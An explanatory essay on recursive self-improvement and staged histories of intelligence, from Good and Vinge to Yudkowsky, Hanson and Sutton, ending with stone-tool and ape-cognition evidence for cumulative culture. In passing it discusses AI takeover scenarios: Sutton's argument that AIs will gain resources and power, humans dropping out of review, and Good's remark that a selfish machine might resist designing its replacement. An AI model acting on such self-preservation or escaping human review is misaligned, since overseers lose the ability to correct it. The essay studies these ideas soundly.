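# From tool use to self-improving AI: staged accounts of the intelligence explosion, and whether its last step is predictable

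## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to predict one?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. The phrase goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

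For decades this was speculation about a distant future, but AI companies are now close to planning for it. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that the leading companies already use their own best models to help build the next ones. They also cite OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Some observers see this as the start of Good's loop, while others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

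Several writers also give staged accounts, which are histories told as a sequence of steps that end with the explosion. In these accounts, life, then tool-using minds, then accumulated culture each changed how intelligence grows, and machines that create better intelligence come next. If the steps follow a pattern, the last one may be predictable. But "predictable" and "self-improvement" can each mean several things, and people who argue about the subject are often answering different questions.

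### Human-level AI, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement

Human-level AI is AI that does intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. AI research matters most here, because Good's loop depends on machines that are good at designing machines. Skill at AI research and skill at other intellectual work might not arrive together. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two milestones that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps separate: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Some people at the CSET workshop found it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would do well at many other things. Others expected each new field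 to require its own costly data.

One definition of superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead compares the machine with large organisations of people. By that standard, ten thousand copies of a human-level system working together might count as superintelligent, even if no single copy outdoes a good scientist. Good had already remarked in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that if machines communicate closely enough, whether they are one machine or several is a matter of definition.

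Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI contributing to the development of better AI, which then contributes more. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He includes loops in which humans still do almost all of the work and loops in which AI does all of it, whether their gains explode or quickly fizzle out. So RSI might lead to an intelligence explosion, but it could also go on for a long time without one.

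Others use the term much more strictly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. By that standard RSI has not started, since the article reports that human researchers are still in control at Anthropic. By Ord's standard, small instances go back at least to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. Whether a headline reports that RSI has begun may therefore depend only on which of these two definitions it uses.

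The process is recursive because it improves the ability to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the term in this sense in 2001 and 2007, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). A chess program that plays itself millions of times gets better at chess, but no better at designing chess programs. The criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this checkable in principle. Each system in a whole line of systems has to help build a next one that achieves an equal further gain for less effort, or a bigger gain on the same budget.

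### What the "self" is

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the idea, asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what precisely the "self" is. The term "recursive self-improvement" is used for three different processes.

A machine can edit its own files, keep the changes and run the changed version, which then makes the next round of changes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives a similar definition. The strictest design of this kind is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

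A machine can also build a successor with a new design and leave itself unchanged. Good described this in 1962. People would educate a machine, explain to it how it is built, and then have it design a bigger and "far more economical" one. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

A research organisation can also speed up because it uses AI, without anything literally improving itself. For example, an engineer might have the current model write the code for an experiment and another model grade the results. A few managers then decide what to train next, and the new model arrives some weeks sooner than it otherwise would have. Here, the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to the people and models together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the system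 to include human researchers, laboratories, computing infrastructure and the procedures for testing new models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself.

Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, instead sorts the cases by autonomy. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball (2026) calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron and railways carried the material for more railways. Recursion is strong when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as he knows, this has never happened, even with humans, because parents do not design their children's brains.

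Evidence for one of these processes may be poor evidence for another. A company whose AI writes most of its code has a good coding tool, and perhaps a faster laboratory, but this doesn't show that the AI could produce the next system without people choosing the problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly cautions that a growing share of work done by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

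*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need better chip designs, and those that need more chip factories as well. Training a new model takes far less time than building a factory, so how quickly an explosion could happen depends on which of these the feedback loop includes.

### Four predictions

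Someone who switches on a kettle holding a litre of water knows that it will boil and can calculate roughly when. Heating the water from 20 to 100 °C takes about 335 kilojoules, which a two-kilowatt element supplies in just under three minutes, ignoring heat loss. But she can't predict where on the metal the first bubble will form, because that depends on scratches and pockets of trapped air too small for her to see.

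The three questions concern the same kettle, but answering each requires different knowledge. General physics is enough to predict that the water will boil, predicting when requires a couple of measurements, and predicting the bubble would require a microscope. Even the safest prediction, that the water will boil, holds only if nobody switches the kettle off.

One might predict four things about an intelligence explosion: that machines will start creating better intelligence, when they will start, how fast growth will be afterward, and what the resulting systems will do. Good made predictions about all four, with very different degrees of confidence.

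Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine exists, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This claim is conditional, because the explosion will occur only if human-level AI arrives and nobody stops the process. Good was less sure that human-level AI would arrive. In 1962 he allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval" and similar work, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

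It is also unclear which event counts as the step. Good tied it to a level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* places it at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability produces enough extra progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of further gains. This threshold is like that of an epidemic, which spreads once each case causes more than one new case. A laboratory might cross it before its machines match people in general ability, long after, or never.

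Good was wrong about timing. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and three years later he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes in his essay *Technological Singularity*. Both dates have passed. That counts against Good's ability to forecast dates but does little to weaken his conditional claim, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

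A forecast also has to specify which event it is dating. Mowshowitz points out that RSI does not begin at one fixed moment, and he lists several events that forecasters might be dating, including the arrival of a system with a particular capability, the first effects on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people's forecasts may differ by years only because they are dating different events.

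The step could also occur without explosive progress. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen, with fields such as medicine making "giant strides every month". Toner and colleagues describe two versions of the same model, and in both AI does a growing share of AI research. In one, the boost to productivity starts at perhaps 20 per cent and climbs to ten, a hundred and a thousand times what humans alone could do. In the other, the extra research yields too little further improvement, and capabilities level off early. The outcome depends on the returns to research and on how long each round of the loop takes, called the generation time.

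The speed of progress can also be measured against either work or calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that each further improvement may take more work than the last while progress still accelerates in calendar time, because more contributors work in parallel and nobody has to redo what others have shared. A forecaster who says that ideas are getting harder to find and one who says that progress is speeding up could therefore both be right.

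Good mostly declined to guess what the later systems would be like. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote in 1965, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He did expect the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading systems are very large neural networks, so he seems to have guessed the right kind of machinery, though he got the date wrong by decades. The systems' capabilities and aims are harder to foresee than what they are made of. Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that superintelligence could do anything. It might still fail to cure ageing or to build nanobots that rearrange matter at will.

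### Three ways of predicting

One way to predict an intelligence explosion is to extend a historical sequence. The forecaster lists and dates the earlier steps in the growth of intelligence, or of the economy, looks for a pattern in the intervals, and uses it to predict the next step. In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky gave the name Accelerating Change to a school with a related view. In its strong form, that view holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves and is therefore predictable. Extending a sequence can produce a date and perhaps a pace, but it works only if the earlier steps and the next one all belong to a single series.

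Good himself reasoned from premises, without dates or data. If a machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, and designing machines is one of them, then the machine can design better machines than people can. An argument of this form can support the claim that something will happen under stated conditions, but it does not by itself give a year. It is only as strong as its premises, including any that Good left unstated, such as that there is always a better machine left to design and that finding it does not take ever longer.

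The remaining way, which has only recently become possible, is to measure the loop as it runs. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking, inside AI companies, how large the tasks are that staff hand over to AI, how often a human has to step in, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how long a company keeps its best model to itself before releasing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a measurement of this sort in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the recent pace of improvement at Anthropic at about twice the earlier one.

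People also disagree about whether measurements can settle the question in advance. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at their workshop could account for the other's evidence without changing its own view. When someone who expects slow progress points to models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress might blame the software tools around the model and wait for better ones. The growing share of research tasks that AI can do might seem to support fast progress, but skeptics can reply that these are the tasks that are easy to specify and check. If nobody has yet seen a major bottleneck, there may be none, or it may not have started to slow progress.

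## Which stages do accounts of growing intelligence name?

At least seven writers or groups of writers have listed the stages by which intelligence grows. Their lists all begin in nature and end with thinking beyond what unaided people can manage, but the writers don't agree on what to list. Some list faster and faster ways of trying out ideas. Others list the places that hold information, the things a creature can redesign about itself, or the size of the group that does the thinking.

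### What each list is a list of

The shortest account, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), has three steps. It starts with natural selection, which tests a design by whether the creature that has it lives or dies. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines would run these imagined trials much faster still, and Vinge thought the change would be as great as the one that separates people from "the lower animals".

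Vinge's comparison explains the step from people to machines only by speed, but one of his own examples suggests that speed may not be enough. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to a human insight, and he seems to doubt it. If he is right, speed alone can't explain the step from animals to people. He does separate "weak superhumanity", human-style thinking made faster, from "strong superhumanity", a different quality of thought, but he finds it hard to say what the strong version would be like.

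The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts much earlier, with the Big Bang. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides history into six epochs according to what carries information. At first atoms carry it, then DNA, then patterns in brains, then the designs of hardware and software. In the fifth epoch human intelligence merges with its technology, and in the sixth the result spreads through the universe. Kurzweil links the epochs through "indirection", by which he means that evolution uses each epoch's way of handling information to create the next. For example, DNA produced brains, and brains produced computers.

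Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still placed humanity in the fourth epoch. He expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from the people. He has long predicted that this will happen in 2029. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud. Kurzweil's last steps differ from Good's explosion because people become part of the intelligence that grows.

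The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. He calls a creature's body its hardware, and its knowledge and skills its software. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, can redesign neither during its lifetime, so any improvement has to come from evolution. Life 2.0, chiefly humans, can redesign its software, for example by learning French or carpentry, but not its hardware. Life 3.0 could redesign both. Tegmark allows for in-between cases, such as a person with a pacemaker, which is a small hardware upgrade.

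Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, named four great stages of the universe in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: stars, planets, life and designed entities. He described people, animals and plants as replicators, and said parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Designers do understand what they make, Sutton argued, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds, and eventually AIs will design other AIs. He calls this new period the Age of Design in the title of a talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which the Canadian AI institute Amii recorded.

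It isn't clear that today's AI belongs in Sutton's last stage. Engineers write the procedure that trains a large neural network, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers inside, and nobody fully understands the result. Current systems therefore fall somewhere between a child, which parents make without understanding how it works, and a bridge, which engineers design. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton predicts that future systems will learn from experience instead of human data. Much of what they know would still come from training and not from a designer, so the change he hopes for may not bring them much closer to the bridge.

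Yudkowsky gave his version in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. When Hanson (2008) tried to restate Yudkowsky's argument in *AI Go Foom*, Yudkowsky replied that he himself was fitting curves to the history of "optimization", by which he means any process that hits a tiny target among a vast number of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, so whatever produced the car was good at hitting small targets. Natural selection and human intelligence can both do this. Yudkowsky's sequence runs from natural selection, through animal brains, to human brains that pass on what they learn, and then to an AI that rewrites its own code.

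In two of the accounts, the explosion is already under way. In the undated essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the programmer Tim Tyler traces it to the first brains, which let animals evaluate actions by simulating them. He says it sped up when animals began using intelligence to choose mates, and again with non-genetic inheritance, tools, and networks up to the internet. Tyler expects machines to take over the remaining human work one task at a time.

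Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work with Google, also think that the explosion is "already here" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that each earlier explosion created a new social unit of thinking rather than upgrading individual brains. Primate groups came first, then human language, which let knowledge accumulate without each person having to rediscover it, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. The system he worked in was, in effect, more intelligent than he was. AI adds a further unit of people and AI agents working together.

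| Account | Steps, in order | What changes | What does the improving | Status of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Natural selection; human foresight; machine simulation | Speed of testing ideas | Selection, then minds, then machines | Will happen if it can |
| Kurzweil | Physics and chemistry; DNA; brains; technology; merger; the universe "wakes up" | What carries information | Evolution, then human design, then merged intelligence | Certain |
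| Tegmark | Life 1.0; Life 2.0; Life 3.0 | How much of itself life can redesign | Evolution, then learning, then design | Possible, perhaps this century |
| Yudkowsky | Natural selection; animal brains; human brains with culture; self-rewriting AI | What does the searching | Selection, then human brains, then the AI itself | Happens only above a threshold of ability |
| Tyler | Brains; mate choice; inheritance outside genes; tools; networks | How many ways there are to improve | Evolution, then people and machines jointly | Already under way |
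| Sutton, interviewed by Patel | Stars; planets; life; designed entities | How new things come about | Physics, then replication, then design | Inevitable |
| Evans and colleagues | Primate groups; language; writing, law and bureaucracy; people with AI agents | Size and form of the thinking group | Social organisation | Already here |

### Did culture already close the loop?

The accounts in the table disagree mainly about whether anything has improved its own ability to improve before. Yudkowsky thinks hardly anything has, while Tyler and Evans and colleagues think human culture has been doing it for a very long time.

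Yudkowsky distinguishes a search process from what it finds. A cat is far more complicated than the process that produced it, which is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. Evolution makes better and better cats, but this doesn't improve evolution itself. Cells, DNA and sex are rare exceptions that did change how selection works, and Yudkowsky notes that biologists organise the whole history of life around such events.

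Brains added little at first, because whatever a cat learns disappears when it dies. A beaver can build a dam but can't work out how to build a beehive. Humans can invent an enormous range of things and pass on what they know. But Yudkowsky calls the human brain a "protected" level, because people improve their sciences and tools while the brain that produces them has much the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Writing and science do change how people think, but not deeply. As he puts it, "the first person to invent Bayes's Theorem did not become a Bayesian", because knowing the right rule for weighing evidence didn't let that person rebuild the brain that does the weighing.

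Yudkowsky uses a wheelbarrow to show what would happen without the wall. Suppose that a labourer pushes it at a constant speed $v$. After time $t$ it has gone a distance $x = vt$, which is a straight line on a graph. Now suppose that its speed is always proportional to how far it has already gone, so that $dx/dt = kx$. The distance then grows exponentially, as $x = x_0 e^{kt}$. A barrow that starts one metre along the path and moves at one metre per second is 11 metres along after ten seconds. If its speed in metres per second instead always equals its distance in metres, it is about 22 kilometres along. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could rewrite whatever makes it intelligent would move history from the first case towards the second, in which progress speeds up further progress.

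This would happen only if the AI's ability at the task were above some level. Yudkowsky compares a weaker AI to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also concedes that "all of this is still mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

Tyler thinks this account is wrong about what is improving itself. He calls it a fallacy to argue that the explosion can't have begun because individual humans aren't getting smarter. Networks of people, not individuals, design modern machines with the help of other machines, and both the networks and the machines keep getting better. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, so processors already help to produce their successors. Tyler also points to programming tools that reorganise code, test it and translate it from languages that people find easier to write. He thinks the self-improving system already exists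 as "the man-machine civilisation".

Brains and culture depend on each other, so it makes little sense to ask which contributes more. Yudkowsky's evidence for brains is that teaching chimpanzees the scientific method wouldn't get anyone very far, which is a good reason to think culture can do little without a human brain. But a brilliant person who inherited no language, mathematics or tools wouldn't get very far either. Brains and culture combine like the length and width of a field. If the width stays fixed, the field can keep growing for a long time, but only in length.

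The two sides can agree about the past. Culture created a feedback loop, since knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but the human brain, one of the loop's main parts, stayed fixed. The acceleration of technology doesn't show which side is right, because Yudkowsky also expects a fixed brain to produce acceleration, as each discovery opens the way to others. They disagree about what happens when the brain is no longer a fixed part of the loop.

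Tyler expects no sudden change when people drop out of the process. He argues that machines will already be writing most of the code, and that people will check it less and less often as their confidence grows. But even if machines do most of the work, removing people could speed it up suddenly. Suppose that improving a program takes nine days of coding and one day of human review. If machines cut the coding to an hour, the review takes up nearly all of the remaining time, and dropping it would cut the whole cycle from just over a day to an hour. Tyler's conclusion therefore depends on people reducing their reviews gradually as they come to trust the machines, not on how much code the machines write.

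Evans and colleagues use a different argument against a sudden takeoff. They call the picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", because intelligence has always been social. Part of their evidence is their earlier study of models trained to reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1. It found that the models' working notes resemble a debate between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections. Deliberately strengthening this pattern improved the models' accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

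That is a reason to think that debate is a good way to reason, but it is a weak objection to Yudkowsky. A model that debates itself is still one program that someone could copy or rewrite, and in principle it could do the rewriting itself. Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" without Good's central idea of machines designing better machines. They describe agents that copy themselves, split up a task and combine the results, which adds more thinkers without necessarily producing better ones. Their claim that the explosion is already here is therefore compatible with the view that Good's has yet to start.

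Placing the great change at culture may also make it harder to argue for another one. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* compares species without culture, which lose everything each generation learned when it dies, with humans, who pass on part of it. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead. If humans pulled away from other animals because they stopped losing what they learned, that was a change they could make only once. AI developers already save their code, data and trained models, so an AI can't gain much from the same change.

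### Who chose the stages?

Writers on growing intelligence describe the same past, but each chooses the events that matter to a particular theory. Yudkowsky doesn't include farming as a stage, and when Hanson pressed him on it, he admitted that he hadn't thought of it as a major innovation. Hanson, who studies economic growth, counts farming as one of the last three great transitions, along with the arrival of humans and of industry. Kurzweil puts farming, writing, printing and the computer into a single epoch. Evans and colleagues give language and writing a step each and leave out both farming and industry. Sutton puts everything from the first cell to the internet into one stage.

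Kurzweil's 2005 book plots major events by how long ago they happened and how long the next one took to arrive, on logarithmic scales where each mark is ten times the last. The events fall roughly on a straight line, from the two billion years between life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To show that the line doesn't depend on his own choices, Kurzweil adds fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis merged such lists into 28 milestones, which form a similar line.

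The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same line would appear if people remembered recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian names three events for each tenfold step back in time, perhaps at 1,000, 464 and 215 years ago, with the next group starting at 100. The gaps between these dates are 536, 249 and 115 years, each about 54 per cent of the age of the earlier event. On Kurzweil's plot these points form a straight line even if the pace of history has not changed, and fifteen historians with the same habit would all produce such a line.

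The acceleration may still be real. More does seem to happen in a modern century than in an ancient one, and measures such as population and computing power don't depend on choosing milestones. But the lists can't provide independent confirmation. Their entries also aren't obviously events of one kind. Kurzweil's chart counts the class of mammals as one event and the personal computer as another, and Modis's milestones include an asteroid collision.

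Hanson tried a better test by turning Yudkowsky's sequence into predictions about the past. If changes in what does the searching matter most, the start of natural selection and of human culture should have brought the largest jumps in growth. Changes such as cells, sex, writing and science should have brought smaller jumps, and ordinary inventions smaller ones still. He compared this ranking with one source's list of the five most dramatic events in the traditional fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two belonged to the middle group and none to the top one. Hanson granted that the fossil record is poor, and concluded only that it "doesn't strongly support" the ranking. He also thought that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

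Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was over-interpreting him, and that farming mattered to his story indirectly. It produced surpluses, which led to tax collectors, governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. Hanson then asked why we should expect the kind of change Yudkowsky cares about to cause a speed-up in the future if such changes didn't cause the past ones.

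Yudkowsky could say that he was never counting economic growth. He wanted to graph the search power put in against the good designs that come out, but nobody has a unit for either. He admitted in another post from the debate that discoveries are so different that it's hard to find "a common currency for them". So his sequence avoids Hanson's objection only by becoming very hard to check against the record, while Hanson's stages at least come with numbers.

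### Does a list give a reason to expect the next item?

A baby learns to crawl, then to walk, then to run. Each stage is faster than the last and builds on it. A parent with an accurate record of these stages would still be wrong to expect flying next. The child progressed because its muscles and nerves were maturing, and that process doesn't lead to flight.

The important question is therefore whether a single cause produced all the earlier steps and is still at work. Kurzweil comes closest to naming one. He uses "indirection" to mean that each epoch creates the next, but "creates" covers very different processes. Natural selection produced brains over hundreds of millions of years without any goal, while engineers built computers on purpose. Knowing that one process led to the other isn't enough to judge how likely either was, or whether merging with machines comes next.

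The other writers who sound most confident mostly don't base their confidence on the list of stages. Sutton told Patel that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable, and gave a four-part argument: no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. This argument doesn't involve stars or planets. Someone could accept it without accepting the four stages, and accepting the stages doesn't require believing that researchers will succeed.

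The same is true of Vinge. He writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" because any country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also describes how the Singularity might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Designers might then fail to automate their increasingly complicated work, and hardware progress would level off. People would see a golden age that was also "an end of progress". Vinge's first two steps would still be true in that future.

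Yudkowsky goes furthest, and uses his sequence of stages to argue against extending such sequences. If the next big invention were a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, he could believe that the world economy would come to double every seven years or so. If it were an AI that redesigned itself, he expected something far more dramatic. Hanson had estimated one doubling time for whatever came next, and Yudkowsky objected that it was far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI. Hanson replied that he had meant his figure as an average over different possible inventions, and that neither of them had claimed that full AI would be the next big innovation.

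A list of stages can still answer someone who says that such a thing has never happened. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a Skeptic sees early humans starting to talk and refuses to believe that this will change the world, because animal brains have been around for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the sort. The Skeptic is right about the past but wrong about what will follow. The Believer replies that something unprecedented has happened before, when the first replicator appeared.

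But the Believer's argument shows only that such changes are possible, not that one is coming soon. On Yudkowsky's own list, the main searcher has changed once since life began, when human brains with culture joined natural selection after more than three billion years. Anyone who expects another change within decades needs other evidence for that timing. Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which would have supported it equally well if he had never mentioned evolution.

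## How did tool-using apes become a species that accumulates knowledge?

On Yudkowsky's list, human brains with culture are the only new kind of searcher since life began, so they are the closest precedent for the step that he and others predict. Hominins, the branch of the apes that includes humans and their extinct relatives, were making stone tools at least 3.3 million years ago. For more than four-fifths of the time since then, known stone tools were hardly more complicated than what an untrained person could work out alone.

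### The stone-tool record

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, include sharp flakes more than ten centimetres long. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the traditions that followed. Oldowan tools, flakes knocked off a hand-held stone, appear about 2.9 million years ago. Acheulean hand-axes, flaked on both faces, appear about 1.75 million years ago, more than a million years and over 40,000 generations after the first Oldowan flakes. By about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in South Africa and Kenya were using the Levallois method, shaping a stone in advance so that a flake of the planned form would come off it.

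Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when hominins developed cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could invent it alone in a lifetime. They counted the steps it took to make each tool. According to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, a 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia took three.

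The count means little unless we know how many steps a toolmaker can manage without inherited knowledge. The researchers based this baseline on the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people flaked stone, and random flaking. These took one to six steps. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that hominin tools stayed within the baseline until about 1.8 million years ago. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven steps, at or just above the baseline's upper end. After that, they took five to 18.

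A tool that takes 15 steps to make is good evidence that its maker learned from others, but the maker of a four-step tool may have learned from others too. Counting steps can therefore show that cumulative culture had begun by a certain date, but it may have begun much earlier. Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist who did not work on the study, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have existed more than 600,000 years ago and left no trace.

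The date also depends on the analysis. In his dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) compared 1,197 collections of stone tools with primate tools and random flaking, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. In the same study, the best-supported dates for a rapid rise in complexity fell within the last million years, though Paige warned that recent sites are over-represented. The earlier date may mark when tools first exceeded what chance would produce, and the later one when knowledge began to accumulate quickly.

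Archaeologists also disagree about what the earlier toolmakers passed on. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. We would expect this if parents taught children without a break, but also if the tools were so easy to make that hominins kept reinventing them. Some researchers argue that toolmaking was too dangerous and time-consuming to learn without copying. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* reviews the risks and time involved and finds this argument weak for Oldowan and even early Acheulean tools.

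Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, asked instead what kind of teaching each of 103 Stone Age practices would have needed to survive. They think hominins could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that modern language took shape between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They acknowledge that their judgments of difficulty come from modern archaeologists, who didn't grow up with these techniques. If they are roughly right, what the staged accounts treat as one step took at least 400,000 years, or well over a million on Paige's earlier date.

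### Using a tool to get a tool

Other animals also show that tool use doesn't have to lead to accumulated knowledge. Some wild chimpanzees crack nuts by placing them on one stone and hitting them with another. An Oxford-led team found that their sequences of actions share many properties with human ones, so the ability probably predates the split between the two lineages, according to the University of Oxford's *Study shows that chimpanzees perform the same complex behaviours*. Most of the chimpanzees, though not all, grouped their actions into repeatable chunks, as people do.

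Some animals can use one tool to get another. In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife, put fruit outside a cage, too far away to reach with the short stick inside. A chimpanzee named Sultan used the short stick to rake in a longer one that lay outside, then used the longer one to get the fruit. In 2007 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave a similar problem to New Caledonian crows, which make tools from twigs and leaves in the wild. The birds had to use a short stick to pull a longer one out of a box, then use the longer one to reach some meat. Four of them got the meat on the first trial.

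This resembles Good's loop on a small scale, except that the short stick only fetched the long one and did nothing to improve it. A crow could repeat the trick a hundred times without getting better at making sticks, and its chicks would start with the same sticks it had, so the chain stops after two steps.

Some animals may accumulate a little knowledge. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a review by Dean and colleagues, who looked for traditions that become more complex or more efficient as animals pass them on. They found the evidence inconclusive for chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows. No other species has built up anything like human technology, even though chimpanzees have had as long as humans to do it.

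### What toddlers do better than apes

Apes can use tools too, so people may accumulate knowledge because they are cleverer in general, or because they are especially good at learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these explanations against each other by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, so the researchers could look for differences that appear before reading and mathematics.

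Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, choosing the larger of two amounts, or picking a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. If humans have greater general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

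| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were much better with the stick. The children did far better on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that set human adults apart.

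About two-thirds of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from one ability, solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The researchers measured this with only three trials, so the overall social score is less reliable than it looks. But cumulative culture needs exactly this ability, and the gap, 86 per cent against 10, is very large.

A human experimenter gave all the tests, which might have favoured the children. The researchers replied that the apes had grown up around people and that the children were shyer than the apes. They also mention that dogs, which humans have bred to live with them, beat chimpanzees on social tasks but do worse on physical ones. Some of the social tasks could therefore measure how well an animal understands humans in particular. The children also did better than the apes on physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause before acting,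 so the researchers allow that the human speciality might be reasoning about unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

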